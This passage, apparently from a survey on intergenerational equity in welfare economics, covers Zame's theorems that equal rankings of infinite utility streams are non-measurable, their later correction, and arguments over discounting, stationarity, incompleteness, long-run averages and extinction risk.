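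Some social welfare functions treat generations equally if they only have to satisfy a condition weaker than strong Pareto. How much weaker depends on the possible welfare levels. Dubey and Laguzzi bring together the results for several conditions, all of which require one stream to be ranked above another only when it leaves no generation worse off.

| Who must gain for the stream to be better | Welfare levels for which a social welfare function with finite anonymity exists |
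|---|---|
| At least one generation (strong Pareto) | None, if there are two or more levels |
| All generations except a share that shrinks to zero in the long run | Any finite set of levels, but no infinite set |
| All but finitely many generations ("almost weak Pareto") | Any set with no part ordered like the integers |
| Every generation (weak Pareto) | Any set with no part ordered like the integers |

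The numbers ..., 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, ... all lie between 0 and 1 and are ordered like the integers. So if utility levels can be any numbers from 0 to 1, no social welfare function combines finite anonymity with even weak Pareto.

For the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, Dubey and Laguzzi give an explicit function that satisfies almost weak Pareto. It ranks the stream with fewer generations at level 1 higher. If both streams have the same finite number, the comparison moves to level 2, and so on upwards. If both have infinitely many generations at the level reached, they tie. For example, (2, 2, 2, ...) is better than (1, 2, 2, ...). The function violates strong Pareto because (2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, ...) ties with (1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, ...), as both have infinitely many ones.

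This is a dictionary order on counts, and a social welfare function can represent it, although none can represent the dictionary order on streams of real numbers. The counts are whole numbers or infinity, and a comparison ends at the first difference, so a single list of finite sequences of counts contains a dividing point between any two streams that the rule ranks differently. If the dividing points have the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a stream's social welfare is the sum of the weights of the dividing points it reaches. The function also satisfies stationarity, because when two streams have the same first period, deleting it reduces the same count by one in both, or leaves it infinite in both.

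### Why an equal ranking is non-measurable

Basu and Mitra's theorem does not exclude an equal ranking that we could describe in words, as we can dictionary order. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that no such description exists. Zame confirmed this by showing that an equal ranking satisfying a Pareto condition cannot be measurable.

Measurability is easiest to explain for streams of zeros and ones. Suppose we set each generation's value in two streams, *x* and *y*, by separate flips of a fair coin. Ordinary events, such as generation five being better off in *x*, then have a definite probability. A ranking is measurable if there is also a definite probability that *x* is at least as good as *y*. More exactly, a set of pairs is measurable if its inner measure, the highest probability of any well-behaved set inside it, equals its outer measure, the lowest probability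 of any well-behaved set that contains it.

Suppose that a complete ranking is measurable and satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto, and that the utilities in two streams *x* and *y* are all drawn independently from one distribution. By the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law, an event that depends on infinitely many such draws has probability 0 or 1 if reordering finitely many of them never affects it. Reordering finitely many generations of *x* or of *y* does not affect whether *x* is better than *y*, so this has probability 0 or 1. By symmetry, *y* is better than *x* with the same probability. The probabilities cannot both be 1, so both are 0, and the two streams tie with probability 1.

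Some stream *z* must then tie with almost every stream. Let *y* be a stream of fair coin flips, and let *y*′ be *y* with generation one's flip reversed. Since *y*′ is also a stream of fair coin flips, both *y* and *y*′ tie with *z* with probability 1, and therefore with each other. But they differ only in generation one's welfare, so strong Pareto ranks one above the other. This contradiction proves Zame's Theorem 2 for the levels 0 and 1.

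When levels can be any numbers from 0 to 1, Zame needs only weak Pareto. Suppose each generation *n* has a ceiling *b*ₙ below 1, and the product of all the ceilings is above 1/2. A random stream then stays below all its ceilings with a probability above 1/2. Adding (1 − *b*ₙ)/2 to each generation's level in these streams makes every generation better off and produces a set of streams with the same probability. If almost every stream tied with *z*, the streams below the ceilings that tie with *z* would have a probability above 1/2, and so would their improved versions. This is impossible because the improved streams rank above *z*, so the two sets have no stream in common.

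### From non-measurable to indescribable

Robert Solovay had shown in 1970 that non-measurable sets depend on strong forms of choice. He constructed a model of set theory, a mathematical universe in which the usual axioms and dependent choice hold but every set of real numbers is measurable. Zame's Theorem 3 follows from this. If we interleave two streams of zeros and ones and read the result as the binary digits of a number, a non-measurable ranking becomes a non-measurable set of real numbers, so no equal ranking that satisfies Pareto can exist in Solovay's model. Svensson's proof shows that such rankings do exist in models with the full axiom of choice. The usual axioms and dependent choice therefore neither prove nor refute their existence.

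Theorem 4 is about definable rankings and allows the full axiom of choice. Zame calls a ranking definable if a formula of set theory picks it out, where the formula may refer to a real number and to ordinals (numbers that extend counting into the infinite). Solovay had also built a model in which the axiom of choice holds but every definable set of real numbers is measurable. It follows that nobody can prove from the standard axioms, including choice, that a particular definable ranking satisfies both finite anonymity and Pareto, although some formula may still define a ranking that does.

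Lauwers independently proved a similar result. Even when the only utility levels are 0 and 1, a complete equal ranking that counts a gain to infinitely many generations as an improvement yields a non-Ramsey set. This is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has one infinite subset in the collection and another outside it. Proving that such a collection exists also requires more than dependent choice.

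*Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2020) shows that a complete ranking with finite anonymity and strong Pareto also yields a set without the Baire property, meaning that it differs from every open set by more than a topologically negligible amount. The independence result therefore no longer needs the assumption behind Solovay's first model, that an inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite number, is consistent with the other axioms. Saharon Shelah showed in 1984 that this assumption is unnecessary for a model in which dependent choice holds and every set of real numbers has the Baire property.

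Dubey and Laguzzi also proved that non-measurable sets and non-Ramsey sets can exist without any complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto. Such a ranking therefore requires more of the axiom of choice than those sets do. In 2026 they showed that, with almost weak Pareto, the cases with no social welfare function are also the cases with no explicit ranking. If the possible utility levels include a set ordered like the integers, every complete ranking that satisfies almost weak Pareto and finite anonymity is non-constructive.

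### The correction to Zame's first theorem

Zame also wrongly claims, in Theorem 1 and the abstract of the article, that every ranking that treats generations equally leaves almost all pairs of streams tied or unranked. In May 2026, Theoretical Economics published a correction, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, in which Greinecker and Nielsen constructed a complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto and strictly ranks almost all pairs.

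Their construction changes Svensson's only slightly. It groups each stream into a class with all its finite rearrangements. Svensson's partial ranking then orders some of the classes, and a version of Szpilrajn's lemma extends this to a complete order with no ties between different classes, which Svensson's own extension could have added. Two streams therefore tie only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other. Since a given stream has only countably many finite rearrangements, a second stream drawn at random has probability zero of being one of them.

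Zame mistakenly treated inner measure as additive. He correctly showed that the set of pairs in which *x* is better has inner measure 0, and so does the set in which *y* is better. He then concluded that their union also has inner measure 0. In Greinecker and Nielsen's ranking, the union contains almost every pair, so it has measure 1. Each set has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1, which is as far from measurable as possible.

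The faulty step does not affect Theorems 2 to 4. To prove Theorem 2, Zame assumes that the ranking is measurable and derives a contradiction. Under that assumption the measures do add up, so the step is valid. Theorems 3 and 4 depend on Theorem 2, so they are unaffected too.

For the same reason, the claim in Theorem 1 remains true of measurable rankings, including the explicit ones that economists use. Two streams generated by coin flips both have a long-run average of 1/2 with probability 1, so a ranking by long-run averages does not place either above the other. The overtaking criterion leaves almost all such pairs unranked because the two running totals keep overtaking each other. Dubey and Laguzzi prove a topological counterpart. If a ranking satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto, and its strict preferences have the Baire property, then the pairs it strictly ranks form a topologically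 negligible set.

In the probabilistic version, "almost all" refers to two streams drawn from the same distribution, which differ only by chance. If instead each generation has a 60 per cent chance of a good life in one stream and a 50 per cent chance in the other, the first stream's lead grows without limit with probability 1, and the overtaking criterion ranks it higher.

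## What the theorems imply for a zero rate of pure time preference

Svensson's ranking shows that a zero rate of pure time preference is consistent with strong Pareto and a complete ranking. But the theorems show that supporters of a zero rate have to reject continuity, stationarity, completeness, strong Pareto or the infinite future itself. Koopmans and Arrow thought this was too much to give up and accepted discounting.

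### Accepting discounting

Koopmans accepted discounting with some regret. In 1965 he admitted to "an ethical preference for neutrality as between the welfare of different generations", but set it aside because it conflicted with his other postulates. In his Nobel lecture ten years later, he defended discounting on moral grounds. He argued that it only denies distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption, and that present generations would have to give up a great deal to provide it. He called this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin", a line that Lauwers quotes.

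In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (2018), Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern distinguish two arguments in Arrow's lectures of the 1990s. The strong argument is that weighting generations equally is logically inconsistent with Koopmans's other conditions. The weak argument is that equal weights require too much saving. In Arrow's example, an investment yields a small return for ever, and equal weights would require the first generation to give up almost everything. This holds even if extra consumption adds less and less to welfare, because the number of beneficiaries is unlimited.

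The weak argument concerns what we may demand of people. One can agree that the future is better if the first generation saves nearly everything, and still deny that it has a duty to do so. A limit on required sacrifice would protect the first generation without reducing the weight of anyone's welfare. Discounting does more, because it also makes it easier to justify harming later generations to benefit earlier ones. Lauwers objects that the argument assumes welfare never falls over time. If growth gives way to decline, Koopmans's small sin could become a serious one.

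Chichilnisky and colleagues also doubt that Koopmans and Diamond meant their early results to settle whether society should discount the welfare of future generations. Koopmans's 1960 paper was about a consumer's impatience, and Diamond told Stern that the results should not decide that question.

### Dictatorship of the present

Chichilnisky objects that discounting imposes a dictatorship of the present. Like eventual blindness, this means that no change after some late enough date can reverse a preference. Discounted utilitarianism has this property when welfare levels lie between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a stream of 239 periods at 0.6 followed by 0 for ever ranks above one of 239 periods at 0.5 followed by 1 for ever.

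Lauwers's forest is a practical case, since the plan that discounting favours leaves infinitely many generations with nothing.

Chichilnisky's remedy is to rank streams by a weighted average of the discounted sum, scaled so that its weights add up to one, and the level the stream approaches in the long run. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best destructive plan for the forest has a scaled sum of 0.302 and a long-run level of 0, while sustainable cutting scores 0.25 on both. The sustainable plan therefore ranks higher if the long-run level has a weight above about 17 per cent. This ranking still violates finite anonymity, because a good period counts for more if it comes earlier.

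### Rejecting continuity

Koopmans defended continuity by arguing that a small change in a prospect should not drastically change its place in the ranking. But a change that is small for each generation can be large in total. The total utility of the stream (1.001, 1.001, ...) exceeds that of (1, 1, ...) by 1 after a thousand generations and by 1,000 after a million, and the difference grows without limit.

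Diamond's proof depends on this difference. Each stream *u*ₖ in his sequence falls short of the limit *v* by 1/2ᵏ for each of 2ᵏ generations, so the total shortfall is always 1. Someone who adds up welfare impartially can reply that the total shortfall is what matters, and so these streams never get close to *v*. As Lauwers points out, the choice of distance determines what continuity requires, and with some distances every ranking is continuous.

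A theorist who rejects sup-metric continuity can still require other kinds of robustness. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) uses a condition that connects infinite streams to long finite ones. It applies to pairs of streams in which every utility after period *n* is replaced with zero. If the first stream is at least as good as the second after this replacement for every large enough *n*, the full first stream must be at least as good as the full second stream. A ranking can satisfy this condition together with finite anonymity and strong Pareto.

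The more serious reply is that giving up continuity does not produce a usable complete ranking. By Basu and Mitra's theorem, there is still no social welfare function. A planner can do without the numbers such a function assigns, but has to know which of two streams is better. By Zame's and Lauwers's results, no explicit ranking can be proved to be complete and satisfy the remaining axioms. Lauwers writes that Svensson's existence proof "contributes almost nothing" to the discussion of how to order streams.

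### Rejecting stationarity

*How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* (Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra, 2020) traces much of the conflict to stationarity. If a ranking gives some weight to the present generation, less weight remains for everyone after it. Under stationarity, the same applies when the next generation becomes the present one, so still less remains for the rest.

Every social welfare function satisfying continuity, strong Pareto and stationarity is a dictatorship of the present, at least for streams whose levels converge. Stationarity also conflicts with finite anonymity, even with much less than strong Pareto. It is enough that a stream never gets worse when welfare rises, that (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) and similar streams rank below (2, 2, 2, ...), and that a very weak continuity condition holds. Without stationarity, these conditions are compatible with finite anonymity.

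Stéphane Zuber and Geir Asheim's rank-discounted utilitarianism satisfies them. It discounts by rank instead of date, so the worst-off generation has the largest weight, the next worst-off the second largest, and so on. The stream (5, 1, 3, 3, 3, ...) is evaluated as 1, 3, 3, 3, ..., and the 5 gets no weight because infinitely many generations are worse off. Lowering the 5 to 3 therefore makes no difference to the ranking, which violates strong Pareto. Dropping stationarity could not have prevented this violation, because neither Diamond's theorem nor Basu and Mitra's assumes stationarity.

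The cost is a conflict between plans made at different dates. Suppose the lowest level has weight 1/2, the next lowest 1/4, and so on, and generation one compares

(1, 0, 3, 3, 3, ...) and (1, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, ...).

The scores are 1 and 1.2, so it prefers the second stream. If generation two applies the same rule from its own period onward, (0, 3, 3, 3, ...) scores 1.5 and (1.4, 1.4, 1.4, ...) scores 1.4, so it prefers to abandon the plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

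Requiring generation two to count generation one's welfare as well prevents this, but makes the ranking of possible futures depend on the past. In general, a ranking without stationarity cannot be both time consistent (later generations endorse earlier plans) and time invariant (every generation applies the same rule to its own future).

Asheim and colleagues reply that a planner who foresees the disagreement can rationally choose the best plan that later generations will follow. In Ramsey's growth model, this can lead to the best rank-discounted plan, but it can also lead every generation to run down the capital stock. The second outcome is possible because no single generation can then stop welfare from falling to zero in the long run, so the rule ranks all of that generation's choices as equally bad. Chichilnisky's ranking has no best plan in this model, because it is always better to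 delay providing for the distant future a little longer, but worse to delay for ever.

In *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, Asheim, Mitra and Bertil Tungodden question a different postulate, that the ranking of options for the present should be independent of what follows. In one ranking without this independence, the planner discounts the future only when it is better than the present. When the future is worse, the whole stream is worth only as much as the future. Under this ranking, any plan that destroys Lauwers's forest scores 0, whatever the discount factor, and sustainable cutting scores 0.25. It satisfies stationarity and continuity and avoids dictatorship of the present, but violates strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

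### Accepting an incomplete ranking

The overtaking criterion is an explicit ranking that combines finite anonymity with strong Pareto. It places (1, 1, 1, ...) above (0, 1, 1, ...) because the first stream's running total is ahead by 1 at every date. It cannot rank

(1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) against (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...),

because the first stream is ahead by 1 at every odd date and behind by 1 at every even date.

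Lauwers regards such gaps in a ranking as the result of an unbiased position. He argues that demanding completeness is not neutral, because it excludes every explicit ranking that treats generations equally and satisfies Pareto.

Better criteria can fill some gaps. Jonsson and Voorneveld take the difference between two streams' discounted totals and let the discount factor approach one. For the pair above, the difference with factor δ is

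1 − 2δ + 2δ² − 2δ³ + ... = (1 − δ)/(1 + δ),

which approaches zero, so the streams tie. Their criterion satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and stationarity. It also implies a simple rule for delay: if a stream has a long-run average, one can postpone it by a generation without loss by giving the new first generation that average. Thus (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) ties with (1/2, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), while overtaking leaves them unranked.

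Under both criteria, (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is better than (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which some economists consider a form of impatience. Indifference to exchanging odd and even periods would make these streams tie, but a ranking with this property and indifference to finite swaps cannot satisfy both stationarity and strong Pareto. Under such a ranking, (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) also ties with (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Stationarity lets us delete the first 0 from both, so (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) ties with (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and therefore with (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). This violates strong Pareto, because (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is better than (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) for generation one and equal for everyone else.

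Jonsson and Voorneveld's criterion is still incomplete. If a stream alternates between ever longer blocks of zeros and ones, its average may never settle, which can leave the right compensation for delay undefined. Goodman and Lederman find a limit on which pairs of streams a criterion of this kind can compare. They characterise a utilitarian ranking as the largest one that satisfies strong Pareto, their requirement about rearranging both streams together, and a further independence condition. Any other ranking that satisfies all three compares only pairs that this one already compares.

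Incompleteness can lead to bad sequences of choices. Suppose a planner who uses the overtaking criterion has chosen (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...). The planner may switch to (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...), and from there to (0.9, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...), because the criterion does not rank the two streams involved in either switch. After both switches, generation one has lost 0.1 and nobody has gained. The planner could refuse any option worse than one already turned down, but then the right choice depends on which options came earlier. Chichilnisky and colleagues consider the resulting unpredictability unacceptable.

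They also point out that these criteria give no satisfactory answer to David Gale's cake-eating problem. Suppose infinitely many generations can share a cake, and each generation's welfare is the square root of the share it eats. If *n* generations share the cake equally, their total welfare is √*n*, so dividing it among more generations is always better. But if all the generations share it equally, each gets nothing. No division is therefore best, and completing the ranking would not change this.

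### Ranking by long-run averages

*The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* keeps continuity and completeness and instead weakens the Pareto condition. The weaker condition requires one stream to rank above another only if every generation gains at least some fixed amount, however small. Among bounded streams that have a long-run average, ranking by that average is the only complete ranking that satisfies this condition, finite anonymity, continuity and two further axioms.

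Under one of these axioms, adding the same amount to one generation's welfare in two streams does not change their order. Together with finite anonymity, this implies that transferring welfare between two generations does not change a stream's rank. For example, suppose (4, 0, ...) and (2, 2, ...) are identical from the third period on. Adding 2 to generation two in both gives (4, 2, ...) and (2, 4, ...), which tie by finite anonymity, so the original streams tie too. We can therefore spread welfare evenly over any opening stretch of generations. The last axiom allows us to judge a stream by replacing everything after a late enough date with the average up to that date.

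But a long-run average does not change when only finitely many generations gain. The streams (1, 1, 1, ...) and (0, 1, 1, ...) tie, and they would still tie if the second stream gave 0 to the first million generations. This is a serious drawback of using the average to get completeness, since a policy whose effects end after a million years would not matter. The average also makes Arrow's problem worse, because any permanent gain of a fixed size, however small, justifies any sacrifice by a million generations.

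The long-run average is the limit of the discounted sum, multiplied by 1 − δ, as the discount factor δ approaches one. Multiplying by 1 − δ shrinks any finite gain to zero in the limit. Jonsson and Voorneveld avoid this by comparing unscaled discounted sums.

Some bounded streams have no long-run average. One could instead evaluate them by the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning, or by the highest. Both methods satisfy all the axioms, so the axioms do not determine a single ranking of all bounded streams.

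### Denying the infinite horizon

If humanity will eventually die out, every possible history is finite and has a total. Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year. The expected number of years, counting the present one, is

1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + ... = 1,000,

so if each year's welfare is between 0 and 1, expected total welfare is at most 1,000. Ranking by this total is complete and gives equal weight to every year that actually occurs. Chichilnisky and colleagues prove more generally that the expected total is finite if individual utility is bounded and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. They conclude that Arrow's strong argument then fails.

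The same approach applies when the world will certainly end but nobody knows when. If one stream overtakes another, it has the higher total for every late enough end date. The streams (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) are unranked because which has the higher total depends on whether the last period is odd or even. With a constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent per period, averaging over the possible end dates puts the first stream ahead by about 0.0005. This lead approaches zero as the risk does. Basu and Mitra had already used vanishing discount rates in 2007 to check the robustness of their own undiscounted criterion.

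Extinction risk does much less to answer Arrow's weak argument. Suppose everyone has the same income, each unit invested this year yields 0.01 in every later year, and doubling consumption always adds the same amount to welfare. With an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year and no pure time preference, people this year should invest about 90 per cent of their income, whereas they should invest nothing if the discount factor is 0.99. The 90 per cent figure would be lower if later generations were going to be richer anyway.

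Extinction risk does not save Lauwers's forest either. A 0.1 per cent chance that each generation is the last has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.999, so the best plan still destroys the forest, with about a 20 per cent chance that anyone is left to suffer the loss. Chichilnisky and colleagues find it less objectionable to neglect distant generations when those generations may never exist.

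The approach also depends on how the risk changes over time. Suppose the chance of surviving to year *t* is 1/*t*. Extinction is then certain in the end, but the expected number of years is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...,

which is infinite. A constant level of 1 and a constant level of 2 both have an infinite expected total, so the original problem returns. The annual risk in this example never reaches zero, but it falls to about one in a thousand after a thousand years and one in a million after a million, as it might if humanity became steadily safer. To keep the expected number of years finite, it is enough for the annual risk to stay above some fixed positive level.

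Population growth can cause the same problem. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year and the extinction risk stays at 0.1 per cent a year, the expected number of people alive rises by about 0.9 per cent a year, so the expected total number of people over all time is infinite.

Any positive probability that humanity never dies out also makes the expected number of years infinite. Chichilnisky and colleagues suggest adding a term for this case, based on the welfare levels that persist in the long run and weighted by the probability that humanity never dies out. If the future is endless, however, the welfare of any finite number of generations has no effect on that term, just as it has no effect on a long-run average.
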